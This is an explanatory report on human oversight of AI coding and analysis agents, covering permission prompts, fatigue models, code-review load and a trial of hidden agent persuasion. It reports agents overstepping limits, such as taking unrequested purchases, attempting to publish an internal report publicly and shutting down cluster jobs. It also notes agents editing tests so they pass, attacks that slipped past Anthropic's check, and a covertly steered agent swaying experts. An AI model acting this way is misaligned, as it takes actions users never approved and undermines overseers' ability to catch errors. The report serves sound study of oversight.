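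Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it also benefits from the conclusion. It reports that business customers who adopt the check submit about 25% more proposed code changes. The developer Simon Willison accepted that asking people for constant approval doesn't make them safe, but pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

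A smaller experiment suggests that how often people block unwarranted actions depends heavily on the setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the task required. Participants who reviewed each action themselves blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's trial.

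The conditions were much easier. Participants had only 18 requests to answer, each in plain language, and no other work to do. More than a third of the requests were questionable, so nobody could get used to clicking "yes" to a long run of harmless ones. Some of the unrequested actions were a matter of taste (88% of these participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight). The two catch rates measure different things, but together they strongly suggest that people can refuse, and that they refuse more when the requests are few and readable.

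Yan also tested a compromise in which people set standing rules in advance for whole categories, such as spending money or deleting things. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups did.

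### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also has some evidence from people working on their own projects. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

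Unlike the trial, this comparison has real stakes, but it has no random assignment. Users chose whether to turn on the check in those months, and those who did may have had safer projects or better backups. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the monitoring flags more harmless sessions from one group, that group's percentage falls even though it has done no less damage. The difference is in the same direction as the trial's, but its 2.6-fold size is not a good estimate of how much harm the check prevents.

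At Anthropic, the check stopped some mistakes that would have been hard to undo. In one case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent began shutting down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The check responded with effectively no delay in both cases.

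An automatic check has to be correctable too, since one fault in the classifier can affect every customer. A repair also reaches every customer at once, and there is no comparable repair for inattentive people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic a set of simulated attacks that got past the check, and Anthropic changed it. Apollo then ran a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The revised check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

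Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice is consistent with its results, which compare the check with typical users, not with an attentive engineer examining one important change. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they already look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

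The other common objection to human review, that it is too slow, also played a part in the change. Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that approving every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. Each decision can be quick. Yan's participants made 18 in about 142 seconds, or roughly eight seconds each, and at that pace 300 requests would take 40 minutes. More time is probably lost waiting for the user to respond, because an agent that needs permission at midnight does nothing until its user wakes up.

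### Asking about plans

Claude Code also has a mode in which the agent studies a project and writes a plan, and by default it can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission requests. This might mean that people review much better when they judge a whole approach.

A plan is easier to review because it arrives once instead of every few seconds, and the user can compare it with what she asked for. It can also reveal the problems that most often lead developers to intervene. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason.

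The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because many rejections may be requests for a different design rather than responses to danger. To reject a plan in Claude Code, the user picks an option labelled "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change. Anthropic didn't plant faults in plans as it planted dangerous commands, so nobody knows what share of bad plans users stop. The difference does show that the same people who approve almost every command are willing to say no. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach, since an agent may respond to a refused command by trying another way to do the same thing.

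People can also accept plans uncritically. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 participants writing tasks in which an AI system produced both a plan and a draft. Some participants first had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, and others had to consider how the result would change if one step were different. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

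Merely displaying the assumptions may help less. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and became more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that making people answer a question works better than giving them more to read.

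A plan also leaves out details that can matter a great deal. A user may sensibly approve a plan to "reset the test database" without learning that the command will reset the live one. Some checking therefore has to happen during the work. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) disliked confirming every step, which took too much effort, and confirming only at the end, which left long repairs. Claude Code's plan screen lets the user approve the overall approach, which she understands best, and leave the individual commands to the automatic check, which doesn't tire.

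### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. The reviewer's reliability *r*, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of requests already reviewed, ℓ, and on the reviewer's capacity, *C*:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

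A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 60% after 45 requests and a floor of 20% after 65.

Turan applied this to 125 possible actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A scoring system combining fixed rules with an AI model rated each action's risk, and the simulation sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because it scored below the threshold or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to send the reviewer 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

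Turan's study had no human reviewers, and its result follows from the assumption that reviewers become less reliable. Anthropic's trial supports a decline, but its fresh reviewers caught only about 17%, while Turan assumes a fresh reviewer catches everything. With reviewers that weak, shorter queues help only a little, and most of the improvement has to come from better screening before a request reaches them. This fits Yan's experiment, in which one group had a model that approved eight safe actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than people who answered all 18 requests. Both workloads were light, though, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from shorter queues over a long day.

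Turan also had an AI model label the actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real colleagues can differ in the same way about how much risk is acceptable. A catch rate is well defined only for actions that nearly everyone would call a mistake, like the planted commands in Anthropic's trial.

### Redesigning oversight

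One response to all this is to give people a smaller role. In August 2026, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, who had earlier argued against fully autonomous agents, joined Samir Passi of the research organisation Data & Society in calling for the human role to be redesigned instead of abandoned. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long hours of supervising a system that seldom needs help wear down attention and, eventually, skill. They blame the way companies design and deploy agents.

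They also warn of a feedback loop, because developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careless approval more likely. They present this as a potential risk and don't measure it, but with an approval rate of 97%, a developer shouldn't treat each click as a judgment that the action was right.

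Their proposals cover the software and the workplace. The software could make a user record her view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or ask her which assumption her approval depends on. The agent could finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, much as YoloFS does. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They could also split long shifts among several people, stop rewarding volume of output, and make sure the person who approves an action isn't the one who benefits from it.

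The trial was itself a planted-error test, so it gives a rough idea of what some of these could achieve. Breaks and rotation would supply fresher reviewers, but the freshest testers caught only one dangerous command in six. Separating the roles looks more promising, because a programmer who supervises her own agent wants the task finished and so has a reason to click "yes". But it requires a second person, which a freelancer doesn't have. By planting errors, an organisation could at least measure its catch rate, which few can do today. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge, such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to score well without becoming more careful.

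They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a user evaluates a search engine's results after the search, but has to authorise an agent's actions while it works. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people have adapted in the wrong direction, since the share of users with a rule that skips some prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

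Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but they doubt these will solve the problem, because a better screen may not help someone who has stopped reading it. They also support some automation, and their list includes automatic checks for properties that require no human judgment. Anthropic's check mostly fails on a question that does require human judgment, which is whether the user agreed to this particular action. The user is the best person to answer that, but the trial couldn't measure how well she would, because its testers were working on somebody else's project.

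## Reviewing code written by AI agents: speed and scrutiny

Even when nobody approves an agent's individual commands, a person may read the finished code before it takes effect. This is called code review, and programmers have long done it for one another. A reviewer sees the whole change and its description and can spend an hour on it, so she should do better than someone answering Claude Code's permission prompts every few seconds. Programmers also have an unusually good way to undo mistakes that a reviewer misses.

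### How programmers check and undo changes

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe the usual routine for developing and releasing software. A programmer groups related edits into a "commit", which version-control software such as Git records with a short description. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review it. They can comment, request changes, or merge the work into the project's main branch. Developers periodically package the code into a release for users.

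A project has a human in the loop if a person must approve code before it is merged. Many projects don't require this for code written by agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest.

After a change is merged, programmers can use version control to "revert" the commit, which undoes its changes to the code. This is quick for a recent change but harder once other code depends on it. Version control also helps programmers trace errors, because it records which commit introduced each line. But a revert restores only the code, so if a faulty change charged customers twice, someone still has to refund them.

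### The study of 400 reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people review agents' code less carefully as they get used to it. The study covers 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests on GitHub over seven months of 2025. Each of the 400 reviewers had done at least ten, and the study puts each person's reviews in chronological order.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Periods compared |
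|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth of each reviewer's experience |
| Reviews that requested modifications | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Early and late half |

In most of the remaining reviews, reviewers left comments without a decision, so a low approval rate doesn't mean they rejected most changes. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change. Even at the end, approval was far below the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts.

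Yu and colleagues also looked at human-written changes in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of these and 30.7% of agents' changes. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was ten percentage points higher. This counts against the idea that reviewers had simply become more lenient about everything. However, the fall in approval of human-written changes accounts for about half of the swing, and reviewers getting used to agents doesn't explain that fall. The comparison also uses group averages, because too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds of change in both periods.

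The main rival explanation is that the agents improved. Their makers updated them during 2025, and if the code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues have no direct measure of code quality, but they favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Better code could also explain that pattern, since it gives reviewers less to object to. Comments are also an uncertain measure of attention. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers and found that writing feedback ranked lower among the activities that take up their time when the code came from an AI system.

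The better argument compares the effect of a reviewer's experience with that of the date. If improved agents were the cause, approval should rise over time regardless of how many agent-written changes a reviewer had seen. In a statistical model that included both, experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the model can't cleanly separate the two effects. Experienced reviewers may also have approved more changes because they had learned which tasks to give an agent.

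*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged changes from the same period, using a related dataset. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. Agents' merged code was therefore still somewhat worse during the months when reviewers came to approve it more readily. The study doesn't report whether the gap was closing. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports a decline in changes that led to bugs, and suggests that either better agents or better-informed reviewers could have caused it.

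Other evidence suggests that people take more trouble over agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This analysis compares agents' code with people's, while the 400-reviewer study compares early reviews with late ones, so both findings could be right. The 400-reviewer study is good evidence that reviewers came to approve more and write less, but weak evidence that they approved too much.

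### Waiting time and reading time

Reviewers took more than three times as long but commented less. The 13.5 hours run from the opening of a pull request to its review, so they include time when nobody was looking at it. A reviewer who gets to a change after 13 hours and reads it for two minutes has a long review time despite giving the change very little scrutiny.

Meta (2022) separately tracked how long a change waited for reviewers to act ("Time In Review") and how long reviewers spent looking at it ("Eyeball Time"). Meta wanted to shorten the wait, and it used Eyeball Time as a safeguard because rubber-stamping would make that figure fall. Yu and colleagues had no data on how long reviewers spent looking at changes, but they suspect that most of the extra time was waiting.

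A simple queue shows how waiting can soar while reading stays the same. Suppose that changes arrive at random, that reviews vary randomly in length, and that the team handles one change at a time. Then, in working days,

average time per change = 1 / (changes the team can review per day − changes arriving per day)

Review time includes both waiting and reading. A team that can review 20 changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of 24 minutes reading each one.

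| Changes arriving per day | Average reading time | Average waiting time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | A tenth of a day |
| 15 | 24 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | A fifth of a day |
| 18 | 24 minutes | 3 hours 36 minutes | Half a day |
| 19 | 24 minutes | 7 hours 36 minutes | A full day |
| 20 or more | 24 minutes | Keeps rising | No limit |

When arrivals rise from 10 to 19, the work nearly doubles, but each change takes ten times as long to get through review. Even at exactly 20, the backlog grows without limit, because the team can't recover the time it loses when there is nothing to review.

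The same formula shows why busy reviewers are tempted to skim. With 19 changes arriving daily, a team that spends 9% less time on each can handle 22 a day, and the average total time per change falls from a full day to a third of one. If the team halves its reading time, the total falls to about 23 minutes. Everyone waiting notices the faster reviews before anyone notices what the reviewers missed.

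### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a business software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI; a comparison of developers with colleagues in the same months put the gain from AI use at about 46%.

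The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold and its pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. In the queue above, doubling arrivals from 10 a day would create a backlog that never clears. The company avoided this mainly by sending a smaller share of the work to people. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

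People also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, 21% after the change compared with 39% before, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. If people had read as carefully as before and the code was about as good, the number of reviews with comments should have risen with the workload, although any single approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found no problems.

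Merged changes that a person had commented on could still take days to go through. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and 73 hours in 2026.

Human reviewers at this company left about 9% more comments on AI-written code than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The overall decline in review therefore seems to have come from the workload. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes with traces of AI use and to 46% on changes without such traces, though some of those surely contain AI-written code that left no trace.

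Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. After adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps.

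A project can also put more changes into each release, so the number of releases probably understates the gain. Still, the result supports the objection that human review is slow. It also means that much of the extra code may not have reached users, which leaves people some time to find its faults, as we would expect if the argument for assistants is right.

### Does the revert rate measure errors?

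He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. As output doubled, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Taken at face value, these findings suggest that the company cut back human review without hurting quality.

However, programmers revert only the mistakes they notice. If hurried reviewers let more errors in and nobody spots them, the revert rate stays flat. It could even fall, because fewer people are reading the code. Programmers also repair many faults by writing a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

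Within a week of an AI-written change, code authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after another change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The extra bug fixes therefore apparently reflect more activity overall rather than repairs to the AI-written code. This is mildly reassuring about errors that surface within days.

Many errors take much longer to find. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 bugs in the kernel of the Linux operating system, which runs on Android phones and many servers. Half took more than about eight months to find, and 13.5% took more than five years. In August 2006, a programmer fixing one fault introduced a memory leak that lasted 19 years, because it appeared only when someone ran a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes. People wrote that code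 at human pace, and this did not help them find the leak.

A company whose customers complain will find many of its errors faster than that. But He and colleagues' data end only ten months after the target was announced, so hidden faults could have built up even though the revert rate stayed flat. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) also ran an automatic quality checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents, and concluded in *Beyond Bug Fixes* that a merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

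The records of later fixes also don't show who found the error. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that the same agent opened about 70% of the fixes to agents' changes, and people opened 27%. When an agent opened the fix, a person may well have noticed the error and told the agent to fix it.

A better test starts from known bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the merge and missed the other half. The researchers gave AI reviewers the original changes without mentioning that there was a bug. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

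Overall, the AI reviewer caught 71.9% of the bugs, and a person and the AI together would have caught 82.1%. Adding a person would have raised the catch rate by about ten percentage points, compared with 0.6 points in Anthropic's trial of single commands. The sample was built so that people had caught half the bugs and missed half, so it doesn't show what share of all bugs people catch. It also leaves out bugs nobody has found. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, and their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

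### Options when reviewers can't keep up

The simplest remedy is to make fewer changes. In the queue above, going from 19 arrivals a day to 15 cuts the average time from a full day to a fifth of a day, and reviewers can read as carefully as before. Releases have grown much less than commits, so users might not miss some of the code that goes unwritten. But someone has to impose the limit, and a manager who has promised to double output has a strong incentive not to.

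A team could instead review a random sample. If a share *p* of changes is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty change in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula for a different kind of check, in which engineers at AI companies must explain selected pieces of work to an auditor. A 90% chance of finding a failure requires 22 checks if the failure rate is 10%, and 45 if it is 5%.

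The formula assumes that the checker recognises every failure. If she recognises only half, a 10% failure rate calls for 45 checks, as many as a 5% rate would if she recognised them all. Sampling is a low-effort way to learn that something is wrong with the process. Bodkin and colleagues would pause any release that depends on work its authors can't explain. Sampling does nothing about the faulty changes outside the sample.

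Automated tests can examine every change and don't get tired. Qu thinks they help explain why people now find kernel bugs sooner. People found 31% of the known bugs from 2014 within a year of their introduction, and 69% of those from 2022, though the 2022 figure will fall as more bugs from that year turn up. But tests mostly catch the kinds of fault that somebody thought to look for, and an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass.

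Reviewers can also use AI to help them review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13% to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. A person still makes the decision, but may never look at the pull requests the AI system ranked low.

Meta has gone further. In 2022 it required a review of every change, but *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges many changes with no human review. The system combines fixed rules, a model that predicts which changes will cause an incident, an AI reviewer and automatic tests. Programs that have caused incidents can no longer skip human review, and neither can those whose names suggest that they alter tests. Approved changes from automated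 sources wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them, which puts that person on the loop. Some human-written changes go live at once and are reviewed later.

The system had merged more than 331,000 changes when Adams and colleagues wrote. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and led to production incidents a fiftieth as often. The system selects the safest changes, so one would expect low rates even if human review were very valuable. To learn how skipping human review affects these rates, Meta would have to send a random selection of these low-risk changes to people and compare the results.

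Review after release works best where reverting a change undoes the whole effect of a mistake. Meta also releases changes in stages and watches for trouble, so a fault may reach only some users before engineers roll it back. But postponing reviews doesn't give reviewers more time. If 25 changes arrive each day and the team can read 20, after 100 working days 500 unread changes will be in use. Postponement can get a team through a busy week, but a team that is always overloaded has to make fewer changes or review fewer of them.

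## A randomized trial of analysts working with an AI agent

Overloaded code reviewers may approve changes they have barely read. A specialist who spends an hour on one analysis and chooses the methods herself should be much closer to the responsible decision-maker that advocates of human control have in mind. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence.

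In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference a policy or treatment makes. The specialists analysed data with Claude Code and then recommended a policy. Unknown to them, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each main decision.

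On these decisions the agent worked as an assistant, so any influence it had would remain if companies built assistants instead of agents.

### The task and the four decisions

The board of a fictional farming cooperative had to decide whether to expand an advisory service to all its members or close it. About 40% of members had already signed up. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but didn't define productivity, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The analysts had to make four decisions before they could estimate the gain. The options below follow Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), and the percentages come from 新智元.

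| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted comparison of levels | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership | 81% |

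Difference-in-differences compares how much enrolled farms changed after joining with how much other farms changed over the same period. The alternative compares the two groups' productivity directly and adjusts for other differences between them.

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. Suppose, hypothetically, that the advice raises yield per hectare by 6% and costs per hectare by 4%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 2%, because 1.06 / 1.04 ≈ 1.02. An analyst who measures yield by land would recommend expansion and one who measures it by cost would recommend closure, though neither would have made a mistake.

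The recommendation itself was a fifth decision, and a coin flip also determined which option the agent preferred. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the assigned option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the strongest honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way.

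### What the analysts did

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. An agent with no influence would have matched their choices about half the time. The trial's main estimate is that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). With 50 analysts, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but even 60 points would be very large.

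Analysts often did not object to the agent's preference because they had not yet formed a view. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent stated its preference first on 77% of decisions. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Having a view of their own only partly protected analysts from being swayed by the agent. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent then disagreed, compared with 6% of those where it agreed. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then agreed to change two of the decisions in it after the agent argued for doing so.

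The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of those whose agent favoured closure. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. This doesn't meet the usual 5% standard, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real effect.

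By that stage the analysts may have had little left to decide, because an estimate clearly above or below the threshold largely settled the answer. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis wasn't in the registered plan, which makes the result more likely to be a fluke, but it has an obvious mechanism. If the result holds, a manager who reviews only the final recommendation is checking the step where the agent's influence matters least.

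### The reasons they gave

Afterwards, the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to reread the conversation. Most remembered their choices accurately. When explaining them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

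Confidence ratings also did not help identify the analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions. Those analysts rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and the others rated theirs at 73.

It is still partly true here that people who make decisions have reasons others can question, as the premise holds. If an analyst says she measured yield per hectare because the cooperative can't get more land, a colleague can examine that argument and perhaps refute it. But if the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have measured yield per unit of cost and given a good argument for that instead. So her reason may justify the choice without explaining why she made it.

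People trying to trace an error need the explanation. Suppose a hundred cooperatives expand such services and later discover that rising costs have ruined many farmers. An investigator who interviewed the analysts would hear them all defend yield per hectare as their own choice. She might blame their training, when the common cause was one model's preference. But the saved conversations would show where the arguments came from.

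The analysts may have been aware of the agent's influence even though they didn't mention it. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and someone who has accepted a good argument can repeat it without saying where she heard it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they merely went along with it.

Even before they had AI, experts gave incomplete accounts of their reasons. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed property listings with altered prices to estate agents and undergraduates. The prices swayed both groups equally, and the students admitted it, but the estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, largely denied it. A widely used AI model makes this worse because it can have the same unacknowledged influence on thousands of experts at once.

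### Deference without error

No option in the trial was wrong, so a human in the loop had no error to catch. An analyst who accepts a sound argument for one of two reasonable methods hasn't made an error. Automation bias can only occur where there is a right answer, as in breast-cancer screening, so the 86% does not measure it.

Another experiment does suggest that hidden influence can push people towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option increased preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and more than three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. The study covered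 personal and consumer choices, so specialists with data they can check may do better.

The trial used one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Someone who had advised farmers for a decade might have had firmer views about hectares and costs. The instruction to argue for one side may also have made the agent more insistent than usual.

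Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, which stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. But they registered it after the first 17 participants had begun. The delay gives little reason to doubt a 72-point effect, but more reason to be cautious about the borderline result on recommendations.

Neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals doing a data-science test with an agent. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, though they finished less of the test. Both results are from small samples, but they are compatible, because scrutiny exposes invalid work, while an analyst who scrutinises a defensible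 choice will find nothing wrong with it.

Taking the agent away could also bring back ordinary mistakes. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI, and reviewers who didn't know which analyses had used it found serious errors in six of theirs, compared with three of the 50 done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. But the group was very small, and because these analysts chose not to use AI, they may have differed from the others in skill. Iqbal found that participants who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, so any benefit probably depends on how people use the agent.

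### How much disagreement disappears

If two analysts choose independently, and each is equally likely to pick either option, they differ half the time. Now suppose that both use an agent with the same preference and that each follows it with probability *f*. They differ only when one follows the agent and the other doesn't:

chance of differing = 2*f*(1 − *f*) = 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 24%

Sharing an agent removes about half of the disagreement between two analysts. The chance that they make all four decisions the same way rises from 1 in 16 to about 1 in 3. Among five analysts, the chance that everyone picks the same option on a given decision rises from about 6% to 47%. A board that had commissioned five separate analyses would take their agreement as strong support, even though most of it might come from one model. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus, including in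 reviews of AI safety.

The calculation assumes that experts would otherwise split evenly. If 80% of them already prefer one option, two of them differ only 32% of the time, so there is less disagreement to lose. It also assumes that everyone's agent leans the same way. In the trial, separate coin flips decided which way each analyst's agent leaned, but the assumption is realistic for people who use the same model. When run without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to Cornelißen.

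Disagreement can alert people to a problem before anyone knows the right answer. If one analyst reports a gain of 6% and another reports 2% from the same data, somebody will ask why, and will find either an error or a choice that nobody had discussed. People discovered in a similar way that the missile alarm of 1980 was false. Different decisions also produce evidence later. If some cooperatives expand their service and others close it, they can compare the results, which is what Popper wanted from piecemeal reform.

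Agreement is still better when the shared view is right. Suppose one of the two options eventually turns out to be a mistake. Two independent analysts would both have chosen it 25% of the time, with no disagreement between them to reveal the error. If they share an agent that favours the mistaken option, this rises to 74%, and if the agent favours the better option, it falls to 2%. A shared agent can therefore prevent many errors or spread errors that few people will question, and when the evidence supports both sides, nobody can tell in advance which it will do.

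### Deciding first, and other ways to restore disagreement

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. Cornelißen connects this to anchoring, the tendency of the first figure or opinion people encounter to pull their later judgments towards it, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. An analyst who decides first starts from her own judgment instead of the agent's.

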